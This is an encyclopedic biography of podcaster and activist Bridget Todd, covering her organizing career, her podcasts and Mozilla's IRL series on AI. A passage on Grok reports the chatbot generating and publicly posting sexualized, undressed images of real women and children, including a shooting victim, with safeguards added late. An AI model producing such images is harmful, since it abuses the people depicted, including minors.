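# Bridget Todd's career: from progressive organizing to podcasts and writing about technology

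## Education, teaching and political organizing

Bridget Todd is an American podcaster and author who previously worked in teaching and political organizing. She created and hosted *There Are No Girls on the Internet*, an iHeartRadio podcast about the experiences of women and other marginalized people online. Since 2022 she has also hosted *IRL*, a podcast on the ethics of artificial intelligence from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Her audiobook *Love at First Prompt: AI and the Future of Intimacy*, published by Simon & Schuster in 2026, is about how AI affects love, friendship and grief. According to her profile from Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center, an internet research institute, she is an affiliate of the center and a fellow of the MacArthur Foundation, a large American grantmaker. The center listed her and the MIT scholar Sherry Turkle as speakers for a November 19,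 2026 discussion of AI companionship, the use of chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support.

### Education and Howard University

This account of Todd's education comes almost entirely from two interviews she gave in 2019. In April she told the online magazine HerStry (*Bridget Todd*, 2019) that she grew up in Midlothian, Virginia, and majored in women's studies and English literature. Unsure what to do next, she started a doctorate in literature, but she was unhappy, got poor grades and dropped out. In December she told the careers site Her Agenda (2019) that she also left because much of the work meant studying people who had written decades earlier, while a great deal was happening around her. At the time she thought she had thrown away her one chance at an interesting career. She did not name either university or give any dates in these interviews.

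She then got a job at Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, D.C. According to an undated speaker profile, Personal Democracy Forum's *Bridget Todd*, she taught writing, new media and social justice full time. Todd has called it the best job she ever had, and she credits her students with making her an activist. She told HerStry that they led protests and took up causes while her own politics went little further than angry Facebook posts to friends who already agreed with her. Between classes she interned on the organizing team of a government transparency group, which she did not name, and was fairly sure she was the oldest intern in the city.

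During her time at Howard, Todd questioned President Obama at a town hall for young people in Washington on October 14, 2010, broadcast jointly by MTV, BET and CMT. She asked about "don't ask, don't tell", the 1993 law that barred openly gay people from military service. According to the transcript in The White House's *The President on "Don't Ask Don't Tell" at Youth Town Hall* (2010), she said she had voted for Obama because of his "alleged commitment to equality for all Americans", and asked why he did not end the policy by executive order, as Harry Truman had done with racial segregation in the forces in 1948. Obama replied that the policy would "end on my watch", but that he needed the Senate's votes because Congress had passed a law taking that power away from the president.

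The Associated Press, in *Obama goes after youth vote, gets a grilling* (2010), called the exchange the "newsiest moment" of the event, partly because the Justice Department had asked a judge that same day to leave the policy in place during an appeal. Lawyers sided with Obama on the comparison with Truman. Arthur Leonard, a longtime scholar of LGBT law, told the Keen News Service, in a report carried by the Windy City Times, that Truman had needed only to end a customary practice, whereas Obama faced a statute. Leonard also cited an argument from the Palm Center, a think tank that favored repeal, that a president could suspend such personnel laws in wartime. Todd's comparison was therefore weak, but lawyers were seriously debating her underlying question of whether Obama could do more without Congress.

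Although this is the best-documented episode of her early career, descriptions of her job vary. The White House called her a professor. Jefferson, in *Tough Questions for Obama During Youth Town Hall*, written for the online magazine The Root, called her an English professor. The Keen report called her an English teacher, and the Associated Press mentioned a faculty member without naming her. Todd told Her Agenda that without a doctorate she could never be a tenured professor, so the looser descriptions are probably safer.

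### MoveOn's podcast and the "so what?"

Todd moved into digital organizing, which uses email, websites, social media and online video to recruit people to a political cause and get them to act. An organizer usually begins by asking a list of supporters for something easy, such as a signature on a petition. Those who sign get a harder request, perhaps to give money, call a legislator or attend a rally. Organizers call this progression a ladder of engagement. Because they can count responses to each message, they can also test two versions of an email on a small part of the list and send the more successful one to everyone else.

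MoveOn, a progressive advocacy group, did much to establish the method in the United States. Todd's first podcasting job was on a show connected with it, *The Flaming Sword of Justice*, an interview program about activists and their campaigns. Ben Wikler, a political organizer, hosted the show, and Todd has said she worked as a producer. She told Her Agenda that the aim was to give social justice stories the highs and lows of a Hollywood film, so that listeners would want to get involved. Nobody on the team had much background in audio. In *Why TANGOTI?* (2020), a bonus episode of There Are No Girls on the Internet about her career, she admitted that she had fibbed on her résumé about knowing how to edit sound and then had to learn.

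Todd's dates for the job are a little early. She gave Her Agenda "2011/2012" and said 2011 in the bonus episode, but *Listen to this*, Raptopoulos's article for the Guardian, says Wikler and the programmer and activist Aaron Swartz started the show in January 2012. Wikler relaunched it as *The Good Fight* in November 2013. If Todd's memory of the title is right, she began working on the show in 2012 at the earliest. MoveOn's part is also slightly unclear. Todd said the group produced the show, but a description from the time, on the page for another podcast's interview with Wikler, *Ben Wikler, The Flaming Sword of Justice, Part 1* (2013), mentions only an affiliation. The show's surviving 2013 episode notes don't name Todd, so the evidence for her role is her own account.

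Todd has also described working at CREDO Mobile, a phone company in San Francisco, where she moved for the job without having visited the city before. She gave no dates for the job. CREDO was also politically active, and in April 2013 its leaders joined MoveOn's leaders on *The Flaming Sword of Justice* to oppose cuts to Social Security. In the *There Are No Girls on the Internet* episode, Todd recalled struggling to make friends and going home each evening to a comedy podcast that felt like company. She traces her attachment to podcasts to that period.

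After the MoveOn show, Todd held jobs teaching activists to use stories online. Summing up what she taught, she told Her Agenda that an organizer should be "telling a story with a 'so what?'" The "so what?" is something the listener can do about the problem, such as getting involved, writing to a lawmaker or donating money.

An episode from April 11, 2013 shows how this works. Swartz had killed himself that January while awaiting trial under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorized use of computers. Prosecutors had accused him of downloading millions of copyrighted academic articles. According to the notes in the show's archive, The Flaming Sword of Justice (2013), the program was airing for the first time an episode Swartz had recorded as guest host a year before. The story came from an interview in the episode, in which he told how he had become an activist.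 For the "so what?", the show asked listeners to sign a petition calling for justice for Swartz, share the episode and, if they were in Boston, come to a rally that Saturday at noon. These requests run roughly from the least effort to the most, like the rungs of the ladder. The episode coincided with a week of action to reform the law, so listeners who signed or rallied were joining a campaign already under way.

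By the end of the month Demand Progress, the advocacy group Swartz had founded, had helped defeat an attempt to make the law harsher, but it had not won the reform it wanted. It is impossible to tell how much the episode contributed, since the notes don't give the number of signatures. There is also no sign of whether Todd worked on it. Many other episodes in The Flaming Sword of Justice archive have no request in their notes, so this one is a clear example of the idea but perhaps not a typical one. Four days later the show covered a campaign against the shoe company Reebok by UltraViolet, the women's group where Todd later worked on disinformation.

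### The New Organizing Institute

Todd's next documented role was teaching these methods at the New Organizing Institute, which trained progressive campaigners. Judith Freeman, one of its founders, told the magazine GOOD that it grew out of a retreat she organized in 2004 for 20 to 25 people who were trying to connect online campaigning with traditional fieldwork, in which volunteers talk to voters in person. The first boot camp followed in 2006. Some camps covered data, online organizing and field organizing together. The institute recruited mainly graduating students, recent graduates and people changing careers, and Freeman wanted people who intended to organize for life. She had worked on new media strategy for Obama's campaign. Ethan Roeder, who became executive director in 2013, had been director of data for Obama's reelection campaign.

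In the summer of 2014 the institute held a Harry Potter-themed boot camp. Voqal (2014), one of the funders, described a course that ran from the basics to mobile marketing, online advertising and advanced email management. On July 8 the Washington Post published a feature on the camp, full of references to Hogwarts, the school of magic in the novels. According to InfluenceWatch, a watchdog site critical of the institute, the article called it "the Democratic Party's Hogwarts for digital wizardry".

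That phrase has since circulated in a shorter form. Todd told HerStry that the Post had called her program the Hogwarts of the Democratic Party, and Earwolf's *Bridget Todd*, a biography for the podcast network, puts the same shortened words in quotation marks. Both omit that the Post was describing the institute, where Todd was one of the staff, and that the comparison came from the theme the organizers had chosen for their own camp. The phrase was therefore somewhat less a judgment of one trainer's work than it sounds in a speaker's biography. The extent of her responsibility is also uncertain. Todd said in 2019 that she had worked for the institute training activists; according to the Earwolf biography, she "ran a training program".

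The boot camps were small. InfluenceWatch credits the institute with training 30,000 people in ten years, but the institute's own figures for 2014, which InfluenceWatch quotes, show 2,778 organizers trained, 76 of whom graduated from the data and digital boot camps. People interviewed by the Post said the camp's real strength was its personality and sense of community. In the passage Voqal reprinted, the article presented the camp as the foundation of a liberal network much larger than its classes. The institute did not last long after the article appeared. Much of the staff walked out in 2015, and the organization no longer exists.

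### Advocacy groups, journalism and television

Todd's biographies link her to Planned Parenthood, the reproductive health organization; the Women's March, which grew out of the protests of January 2017; and the cable news channel MSNBC. She "coordinated digital strategy" for organizations like these in the biography Earwolf published, but "led strategy" for them in an otherwise similar text for the SXSW festival, *Bridget Todd*. Neither gives a date or a job title.

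Of the three organizations, the evidence is strongest for Planned Parenthood because Todd described her work there herself, though in more modest terms. She told HerStry that she had "worked on the digital team". That describes a staff job, which could well have involved coordinating strategy, but it doesn't support the idea that she led it. Only the biographies mention her work for the Women's March. Her role at MSNBC is unclear. Her Agenda mentioned the channel among her previous employers or partners without saying what she did there, and the Personal Democracy Forum profile lists msnbc.com among the outlets that had run her articles. She may have done other work for MSNBC as well as writing, but the sources give details only about the writing.

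That writing dealt with race, politics and culture. According to the same profile, she has also written for the Atlantic, the Huffington Post, Jezebel, BuzzFeed, Talking Points Memo and other outlets. It also lists her as a regular contributor to Mic, a news site for young readers, and Generation Progress, the youth arm of the Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute. According to Earwolf and SXSW, she also trained human rights activists in Australia, though neither gives a date.

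The details of her appearance on *The Daily Show*, the satirical news program, are less clear than those of her question to Obama. According to the Personal Democracy Forum profile, she discussed her own experiences of racial profiling, while the Earwolf text describes the subject as racism in general. The Berkman Klein Center now lists the program among outlets that have featured her work on technology, race and gender. None of these sources gives a date or an episode. The profiling account is the most specific and so the most useful, but it too comes from a speaker's biography, which the subject often writes.

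By the spring of 2019, Todd had left full-time organizing for podcasting and had co-hosted the feminist show *Stuff Mom Never Told You*. She told HerStry that she still saw storytelling as a tool for social change and wanted to train others to use podcasts for the causes they cared about.

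## Feminist podcasts, There Are No Girls on the Internet and UltraViolet

### Stuff Mom Never Told You

Todd's first regular hosting job was on *Stuff Mom Never Told You*, the feminist podcast from the Atlanta company How Stuff Works. According to Atlanta magazine's *How Stuff Works*, Cristen Conger and Caroline Ervin hosted it from 2010 until 2016, then left to start their own company. Play Podcasts' episode list for *Stuff Mom Never Told You* shows them still hosting on December 26, 2016, when they discussed the upcoming Women's March on Washington.

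In *Would you rather marry Musk, Zuckerberg, or Bezos* (2026), a listener-mail episode of *There Are No Girls on the Internet*, Todd explained how she came to co-host a podcast with her friend Emilie Aries. Aries was taking over as host and thought Todd would make a good co-host. Todd was in Australia and had to do the interview at about four on a Saturday morning. She also named the universities she had left out of her 2019 interviews, East Carolina for her degree and Maryland for the abandoned doctorate, and described MSNBC as a job where she started doing journalism.

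She therefore joined the show in 2017 at the earliest. She had left by April 2019, so she co-hosted for a little over two years at most. Notes for an October 2025 episode of her later show link to a *Stuff Mom Never Told You* episode on Taylor Swift as Todd's "2016 take", but that date is probably wrong, since Conger and Ervin were still hosting at the end of that year. SiriusXM Media's *(Mini) Mic Interview* (2020) calls her a "longtime host", which slightly overstates her time on the show.

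Todd remembers the early episodes as the hardest, and says that when she revisits some of them she has no idea what she was talking about. A colleague refused to release one of her first podcast recordings because Todd sounded like Valerie Solanas, the radical feminist who shot Andy Warhol. Todd agreed after listening to the recording.

She later returned to *Stuff Mom Never Told You*, and by March 2021 she was calling herself its technology correspondent. She chooses a story, researches it and explains it to the current hosts, Anney and Samantha, who ask questions and add examples. Her own show often carries the same recording. She has done these segments for at least five years. In May 2024, *Stuff Mom Never Told You* (2024) carried her segment on disinformation about women candidates, and in March 2026 she discussed OpenAI's postponed plan to allow erotic content on ChatGPT.

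### Unbossed Creative and other shows

Todd's other podcast credits include *AFROPUNK Solution Sessions*, from the Black music and culture festival, and *UnStyled*, from the women's media company Refinery29. She also founded Unbossed Creative. In September 2020, SiriusXM Media described it as a studio centered on social issues and named Todd as its chief executive. The company shares the production credit for *There Are No Girls on the Internet* with iHeartRadio, so Todd has a business interest in the show she created and hosts.

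Her history podcast about feuds, Next Chapter Podcasts' *BEEF with Bridget Todd*, is further from her usual subjects. One bonus episode is about a dispute between the naturalists John James Audubon and Charles Waterton over birds' sense of smell. The senior producer, Benjamin Austin-Docampo, interviewed the scholar Melissa T. Yang for that episode instead of Todd doing so.

### There Are No Girls on the Internet

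*There Are No Girls on the Internet* began in 2020. Todd, who is often unsure of dates, recalls that it launched in the summer, perhaps in May. The title is an old saying from message boards and online games. People used it to mean that everyone online was a man, and that anyone claiming to be a woman was lying or looking for attention. It also appeared on joke lists of the "rules of the internet".

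Todd's show, There Are No Girls on the Internet, rebuts the saying it is named after. According to its website, women, Black people and other marginalized groups have been at the forefront of technology "since the very beginning", but their stories often go overlooked. The site's main examples, #BlackLivesMatter and #MeToo, are good evidence that women and Black activists shaped how people use social media, but both movements are far too recent to support a claim about the internet's beginnings. The show relies on its historical episodes to support that claim.

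When Todd pitched the program, she compared it to *This American Life*, the public radio documentary show, and Starlee Kine's *Mystery Show*. She felt stories about marginalized people online were usually made in a hurry and deserved the same careful editing. She interviewed possible guests in advance, outlined the conversation, listened to the raw recording several times and cut it into a story with a beginning, middle and end. Michael Amato, one of her producers, remembers her spending tens of hours on each early episode, which they could not keep up while releasing two a week.

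Todd finds subjects by taking a conversation that everyone is already having and looking for the people missing from it. She compares herself to the father in *My Big Fat Greek Wedding*, who can trace any word back to Greek, and says she can explain how any technology story is really about a marginalized person. She says she reads at least three articles on almost any point before making it on air. Her method is good at finding people whom business coverage ignores, but it can also find connections that aren't there, as the father does with Greek roots. Reading three articles protects against factual mistakes but not against choosing the angle beforehand.

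The format changed because production was slow and episodes were finished in advance, which kept Todd from responding to the news. Listeners also told her that they liked the show but didn't feel they knew her, because she kept herself in the background of interviews. The Friday episode, originally another interview, became a roundup in which she and a producer discuss the week's stories. Play Podcasts' listing for *There Are No Girls on the Internet* shows 16 episodes released between October 1 and November 21, 2025, seven of which are roundups. The other nine are interviews, segments shared with *Stuff Mom Never Told You* and discussions of a single story.

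Todd says the roundups now get more listens than the interviews and have in some ways become the podcast. But Amato has noticed that when strangers mention an episode on the social network Bluesky, it is usually an interview. People may listen to the news each week but remember the interviews for longer.

When the program began, only Todd and the producer Tari Harrison had visible roles. Amato, a behavioral scientist who had led the data team at the antismoking nonprofit Truth Initiative, worked behind the scenes and later joined Todd on air. Joey Patt joined as an editor around 2023 and also became a regular voice on the show. Patt edits the Friday shows and sometimes cuts remarks that came out badly, including Patt's own. The team page of There Are No Girls on the Internet lists Jonathan Strickland, longtime host of iHeart's *TechStuff*, as executive producer.

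By mid-May 2026 Play Podcasts counted 412 episodes, roughly 310 hours of audio. The busiest year was 2022, with 85.

### Susan Kare and the Macintosh

Todd makes the historical argument in a second-season episode of *There Are No Girls on the Internet* (2021), a recording of her March 2021 appearance on *Stuff Mom Never Told You*. The episode is about Susan Kare, who designed the icons and lettering of the early Apple Macintosh. Todd had used Macs since childhood but hadn't heard of Kare until she saw a photograph of her on Reddit and looked her up.

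Kare was a sculptor who described herself as completely nontechnical. She was working on a life-size hog when Andy Hertzfeld, a high school friend on the Macintosh team, called to ask for drawings. He told her to buy the smallest graph paper she could find, mark out a 32-by-32 grid and fill in squares to make pictures. Each square stood for a dot on the screen. Her mother had taught her needlepoint and embroidery, which also build images from small cells. Her pictures included a smiling computer that greeted users at startup and a bomb that appeared when something went badly wrong. Todd argues that such pictures made computers less frightening to people who had never used one, and so helped personal computing become popular.

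Todd gives two reasons why people forget women like Kare. One is sexism. The other is that women have often made things such as concepts, icons and the life of a message board, which are harder to preserve than a computer that a museum can display. She cites her earlier interview with Claire Evans, who wrote a history of women in computing and argues that women were there from the start and are not trying to break into a men's field.

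The evidence for Kare's importance is strong, and Todd quotes a 2000 interview in which Kare compared bitmap graphics to mosaics and needlepoint. But that evidence doesn't support Todd's claim that personal computing might have gone in a completely different direction without those sewing lessons. Kare said only that she had practiced several similar crafts before joining Apple. Her icons are also a poor example of work that is hard to preserve, because everyone who bought a Mac saw them. The public forgot her name, which fits Todd's first explanation better than her second.

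Whether the show's central claim holds depends on what counts as building technology. Anney brought up Archive of Our Own, a fan fiction site that she said was built by women and was one of the biggest coding projects of its time. Todd replied that technology is nothing without users and that people who make things with it are architects too. The claim is easy to accept on that broad definition, but if "building" means designing hardware and network protocols, it needs more evidence than one artist, however influential. Todd reran the episode in March 2026.

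### Grok's sexualized images

In January 2026, Todd discussed Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network X, in the Stuff Mom Never Told You segment *How Grok is Hurting Women and Children*. Around the new year, users had begun replying to photographs of women and girls with requests for Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis, and it posted the altered pictures publicly. This was still happening at the time of the segment. Todd argues that it continued an existing pattern across several technology platforms, with roots in wider social problems.

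One of the episode's sources, 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026), makes a similar case about X in particular and describes years of rampant abuse there. Another is the newsletter Spitfire News, whose writer reported that people had used Grok to put a bikini on the body of Renee Good, whom an immigration agent had shot dead in Minneapolis on January 7. The writer had seen one such image on X.

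Other organizations support the most disturbing details. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, also reported the images of Good, as well as an image that added a swastika bikini to a photograph of a Holocaust survivor. It cited a finding by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse imagery, that people had used Grok's separate app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. The SPLC, a civil rights group that tracks extremists, linked the images of Good to a growing male supremacist movement, which is similar to Todd's point about social causes.

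The number of nonconsensual sexual images is less certain. A widely repeated figure is one a minute, or 1,440 a day, but Ms. Magazine's *They Blame Feminism for Falling Birth Rates* makes clear that this is one estimate covering 24 hours. A single day's sample is a poor guide to the total.

Indicator's reporting also supports Todd's main argument well. Members of groups on the messaging app Telegram were swapping tips for making sexual fakes with Grok, and one complained that the public craze would spoil it for people doing it privately. So the demand and the techniques came before the scandal. But social causes don't explain why the scandal broke out on X. KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, noted that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have safeguards meant to prevent such images, although people find ways around them. Musk at first treated the complaints as a joke and posted pictures of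 himself in a bikini, according to Lawfare, a website on law and security. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation. Grok's operators did not add safeguards until two weeks after the controversy began, and KQED later cited an NBC News report that the problem had continued.

A long history of similar abuse arguably makes the company look worse, because it could have foreseen this. That history also means that fixing Grok alone would not be enough. Both points fit Todd's argument, as long as no one uses the wider pattern to excuse the company that released the tool.

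### DISINFORMED, awards and audience

*DISINFORMED* was a miniseries within *There Are No Girls on the Internet* about false information and its effects on marginalized people. According to its Shorty Awards entry, the team made it after Joe Biden chose Kamala Harris as his running mate in 2020, because they expected a wave of racist and sexist attacks on her. The entry cited research showing that disinformation and harassment disproportionately target Black women. A biography of Todd from the Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit, describes the miniseries as covering a wider subject, including conspiracy theories about Covid, gender and race.

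*DISINFORMED* won the Podcast Mini Series category and its Audience Honor at the 13th annual Shorty Awards, which honor work in social media and digital publishing. Two years later, the main show received a Silver Honor for science and technology podcasts. Shorty Awards' *Science & Technology Podcast* lists *Nice Genes!*, from the Canadian research organization Genome BC, as the winner and a Pfizer podcast as the Gold Honor recipient.

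*There Are No Girls on the Internet* won Best Technology Podcast at the fourth annual iHeartRadio Podcast Awards in 2022, according to iHeartMedia's list of winners and the trade publication Podnews. iHeart also honored programs from NPR, the New York Times and other competitors that year, but because it publishes the show, the Shorty for *DISINFORMED* is better evidence of outside recognition.

Little audience data is available for iHeartPodcasts' *There Are No Girls on the Internet*, and awards are a poor substitute for it. Castbox, a podcast app, listed 1,269 subscribers and 58,690 plays when the show had 393 episodes, or about 150 plays an episode. These figures cover only Castbox's own users, not listeners on Apple Podcasts, Spotify or iHeart's app, so they can't be used to estimate the whole audience.

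### UltraViolet and the 2022 midterms

Alongside the podcast, Todd worked as communications director of UltraViolet, which campaigns on gender and racial justice. According to the Family Online Safety Institute's biography, she regularly met leaders from Reddit, Twitter, Facebook and TikTok to press for safer and more inclusive policies, and helped develop recommendations. This is platform accountability work, meant to make social media companies answer for the harm their products and policies allow. The biography doesn't give dates for the meetings or name any policy that changed as a result.

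Her work on the 2022 midterm elections is better documented. On October 6, UltraViolet's press release *Women's Disinformation Defense Project Announces $5 Million Initiative to Support Women Political* (2022) announced a campaign against disinformation and racist or sexist attacks on women running for office. UltraViolet led the coalition, which included Planned Parenthood Votes and the Women's March, both connected with organizations in Todd's earlier career, as well as EMILY's List Action and NARAL Pro-Choice America. The partners planned to spend at least $5 million by election day, November 8, on advertising, media monitoring, pressure on platforms, training and help for local groups.

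The project concentrated on Nevada, North Carolina, Michigan and Florida, where it worked to increase turnout for eight named women, all Democrats, including Governor Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan and Senator Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada. Four won, including all three in Michigan, and four lost. The project's effect is hard to judge from these results because the races were large and expensive and had many other influences.

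Todd, the campaign's spokeswoman in the release, said that media outlets and social media platforms had a responsibility to stop racist and sexist disinformation, and that candidates would not get a fair hearing unless platforms removed deliberately misleading content before anyone complained. She also said the issue "transcends political party lines". That is reasonable as a principle, because women of any party can be targets, but the project itself was plainly partisan. In 2020 UltraViolet's political arm had also bought a six-figure package of advertisements aimed at young, Black and Latina voters, and some of the ads supported Biden.

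Earlier in 2022 the group had worked to get Ketanji Brown Jackson confirmed to the Supreme Court. It said it trained more than 200 activists to respond to disinformation about her, sent material to over 100 partner organizations and published a guide for news outlets covering her nomination. Seventy organizations signed an open letter asking editors and reporters to follow the guide. These are UltraViolet's own figures, and they don't measure how much false information it stopped.

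### Advocacy and neutrality

Todd was campaigning to change the policies of Twitter, Facebook and other companies while hosting a program that covered them. She held the UltraViolet job during the show's busiest year. The show's later Shorty Awards entry, *There Are No Girls on the Internet*, presented Musk's purchase of Twitter that autumn as one of its main subjects. Someone who covers companies she is campaigning to change is not a neutral reporter, because she has reasons to pick stories that help the cause, find a company's concessions inadequate and go easy on allies.

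Todd doesn't really claim to be a journalist. The show's website calls her a "digital activist and veteran podcaster", although 404 Media's *The Tragedy and Ecstasy of AI Companions (with Bridget Todd)* introduces her as one. In the mailbag episode, she said that about 80 percent of podcasting is having a point of view and expressing it clearly and confidently. She tells listeners what she thinks, asks what they think, and expects some to disagree. She believes long episodes help because anyone who wants to argue with her has to hear her reasons first. She said she wanted the show to document the digital lives and resilience of marginalized people, whose stories she thought others told carelessly.

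In an interview on the podcast Follow Friday, *#62 Bridget Todd (There Are No Girls On the Internet)*, Todd also criticized social change movements for expecting newcomers to arrive with the right language and opinions. She argued that this leaves little room for the "messy conversations" through which people become more thoughtful.

Todd's openness about her activism answers much of the objection, because listeners can allow for her politics. But to judge an episode about Twitter, they would also need to know that she had been meeting Twitter's leadership on behalf of a pressure group. The two episodes above hold up fairly well because other people can check their main facts. Her commitments matter most in her choice of stories and her judgments about blame.

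Her relationship with iHeart, which publishes her show, raises a similar problem. In *The Big AI Podcast Rejection*, an episode of There Are No Girls on the Internet released on January 7, 2026, she interviewed Will Pearson, iHeart's head of podcasts, about the company's "Guaranteed Human" policy, which commits it to using only human creators and voices. According to the episode's summary, more than 90 percent of listeners want human creators, and the decision was ethical and good for business. Todd also has an obvious interest in a rule that protects podcasters from AI competition.

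## Hosting Mozilla's IRL, a podcast series on AI

In July 2022, while also working for UltraViolet, Todd became the host of Mozilla's podcast *IRL: Online Life Is Real Life*. The show began in 2017, according to Mozilla's *About IRL*. Veronica Belmont hosted the first three seasons and Manoush Zomorodi hosted the next two. Those five seasons covered online life in general, including net neutrality, trolls, passwords and targeted advertising, according to the list of past episodes on the show's website, Mozilla's *Season 8*.

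Mozilla relaunched the podcast with Todd as host, and the new season served as the 2022 edition of its Internet Health Report, an annual project about the state of the internet and the people trying to improve it. Every season since then has been about AI. In the trailer, Mozilla's *Introducing Season 6 of IRL* (2022), Todd said she was taking "a quick break" from her own podcast, though that podcast's output did not fall that year.

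Mozilla uses the show to promote "trustworthy AI", by which it means AI built to serve the people it affects and protect their privacy and control. The term describes a goal and doesn't set a standard that a product can pass or fail. Jen Caltrider, who led Mozilla's privacy reviews of consumer products, came closest to offering a test in *The AI Medicine Cabinet* (2022), the last episode of season 6. She wanted to know exactly how an app uses AI, whether the AI is biased and how much control the user has, but said that far too often her team couldn't tell.

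### Season 6: AI in Real Life (2022)

Todd's first season ran for five episodes, from July 18 to September 12, 2022, and was about who has power over AI. Guests in Mozilla's *Season 6* (2022) include Laura Nolan, who left Google in 2018 over its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project, and Raesetje Sefala, who maps the legacy of apartheid in South African townships. Other episodes covered election disinformation, medicine and gig work.

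Mozilla released *When an Algorithm Is Your Boss*, the episode on gig work, on August 1, 2022. Todd asked how to defend workers' rights when companies use AI to exploit them. Her question assumed that companies do this, and nobody from a delivery company appeared in the episode to dispute it.

José Gonzalez, a courier in Quito, Ecuador, had worked with one of the big international apps for three years. He said he never knew what he would earn in a day. If a customer or dispatcher found fault with him, or the app flagged him, he could lose hours or drop into a lower category, with no way to appeal. Eduardo Meneses of the technology consultancy Thoughtworks described an app that suspended couriers for two days if a delivery took more than 50 minutes. A fixed rule like that doesn't need AI, so the season was using the term rather loosely. Meneses was helping a labor association and university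 researchers plan an app that would record couriers' distances and pay, but they had not built it yet.

Dan Calacci, a doctoral student at MIT, had already carried out such an audit in the United States. In the summer of 2020, the delivery company Shipt replaced a pay formula that workers could understand with one they couldn't. Workers texted screenshots of their pay to Calacci's tool. It identified the formula behind each payment, showed workers how their pay had changed, and combined the results from hundreds of people. According to Calacci, the new formula significantly cut pay for 41% of workers.

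Gonzalez's story shows why losing work without an explanation is so hard on someone with little money, but one courier's experience can't show how often it happens. The Shipt audit is better evidence of that because it has a number and a comparison. But workers chose whether to take part, and those who suspected a pay cut had more reason to send screenshots, so the figure could be too high for Shipt's workforce as a whole. It also implies that most workers in the data did not take a significant cut, and the episode doesn't say whether any of them gained.

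Todd concluded that the problem was how the industry chose to use the technology, not the technology itself. She called for regulation and a way to challenge decisions made by algorithms. Aída Ponce Del Castillo, a lawyer at the European Trade Union Institute, hoped that a proposed EU directive would give platform workers employee status and let them contest an algorithm's decisions.

The EU adopted that directive in 2024 and gave its members until December 2, 2026 to put it into national law. It is weaker on employment than she had hoped. The law presumes that workers are employees only when the facts show that a platform controls their work, and the platform can try to prove otherwise. But it does give workers a right to an explanation of important automated decisions and to a review by a human.

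### Season 7: People Over Profit (2023)

OpenAI released ChatGPT between Todd's first and second seasons, and season 7 was largely about the kind of AI behind it. Its five episodes came out every two weeks from October 10 to December 5, 2023. In the first, the guests disagreed about whether companies should release large language models openly, so that anyone can download and change them. According to Mozilla's *Season 7* (2023), David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, worried about disinformation, while the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane wanted openness so that outsiders could audit the data. Developers have since released far more capable open models, and by late 2026 the best of them were Chinese and only some months behind the strongest closed ones.

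One episode on public experiments with AI covered self-driving cars in San Francisco and a flawed algorithm for predicting welfare fraud in a Dutch city. Another was about speech technology for languages such as Māori and Kiswahili. The last was about artists' consent, and its guests included Holly Herndon, a musician who lets other people make music with an AI version of her voice.

Mozilla's *The Humans in the Machine*, released on October 24, is about the people who label training data for AI systems. Todd asked whether their work has to be so badly paid and harmful. Richard Mathenge led a team in Kenya for the outsourcing company Sama, on a project he later realized was for ChatGPT. The team spent hours on end reading and labeling graphic sexual and violent text to help stop the chatbot from producing it. He said that Sama gave them too little psychological support and that some of his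 colleagues' marriages ended.

Todd said that junior workers earned less than $2 an hour and that Sama charged OpenAI six to nine times what it paid them. Mathenge wanted OpenAI to deal with workers directly, and Todd suggested that this could raise their pay. The gap between the fee and the wages doesn't show how much pay might rise, because a contractor's fee normally also covers managers, offices and other costs.

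Krista Pawloski described a different problem on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Customers can reject finished work without giving a reason. Each rejection lowers the worker's approval rating, and workers whose ratings fall too low can no longer get jobs. Pawloski's group, Turkopticon, and a worker who had lost her income this way took a petition with a few thousand signatures to Amazon. Pawloski said Amazon admitted that the rejections were unfair but said it couldn't remove them from the worker's record.

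In the episode, Safiya Husain, co-founder of the Indian data company Karya, gave evidence that data work could be better. She said Karya guaranteed workers 400 rupees an hour, about $5 and around 20 times the local minimum wage, and could still make a profit of 30 to 40%. Karya also pays contributors again when it resells a dataset. Her account suggests that low pay is avoidable, though she was describing her own company. The resale payments had so far reached only a couple hundred of more than 30,000 workers, or less than 1%.

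The guests disagreed about what should happen next. Mercy Mutemi, a Kenyan lawyer who had represented nearly 200 data workers, said regulation had to come first because companies would always put profit ahead of people. Husain wanted legally binding ways to share revenue, but also thought a company could already pay well and keep its investors happy. Todd didn't choose between them, but concluded that making AI ethical means considering the people who build it as well as those it harms after release. She urged listeners to trust data workers who say the industry must change.

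Mutemi's claim that a company like Meta could be sued anywhere it caused harm has held up well. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Kenyan courts could hear moderators' cases against Meta, but it did not decide whether Meta was liable.

### Season 8: AI and Us (2025)

After a year and a half, Todd returned with four weekly episodes from June 17 to July 8, 2025. This season was about how AI affects people's private lives and surroundings. PRX, an American public media organization, produced it with the Mozilla Foundation.

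The first episode, *We Found Love in an AI Place*, covers chatbots and dating apps, and includes a half-joking question about whether Todd's new AI boyfriend will be a "green flag" (a sign of a good partner). According to Mozilla's *Season 8* (2025), Todd uncovers racism and bias in the algorithms of most popular dating apps and meets people with better alternatives. Her guests were Apryl Williams, who interviewed more than 100 dating app users for a book on the subject; Jamie Johnston, who founded a dating app for neurodivergent people after being diagnosed with autism and ADHD; and Caltrider.

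More than 100 interviews are good evidence of how users experience discrimination on dating apps, but weaker evidence about the algorithms, because users can't see how an app ranks them and may be unable to tell the effects of that ranking from other users' prejudice. Researchers would need the company's data or a test with matched profiles to measure the algorithm's effect.

Caltrider had read the privacy policies of dozens of dating apps and "love robots", and concluded that the industry was spyware for people's most intimate thoughts. Her team's review of romantic chatbots, Mozilla's *Happy Valentine's Day Romantic AI Chatbots Don't Have Your Privacy at Heart*, warned that "AI girlfriends are not your friends" and that these products specialize in delivering dependency, despite marketing that promises better mental health.

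She had explained part of the privacy problem in season 6, after her team reviewed 32 mental health and prayer apps. A company promises never to share personal data without consent, but under its policy, anyone who downloads the app and registers may count as having consented to the uses described there, which can include targeted advertising or sale to data brokers. She praised one chatbot, Wysa, which let people use a nickname and promised to delete personal details within 24 hours if they entered any by accident.

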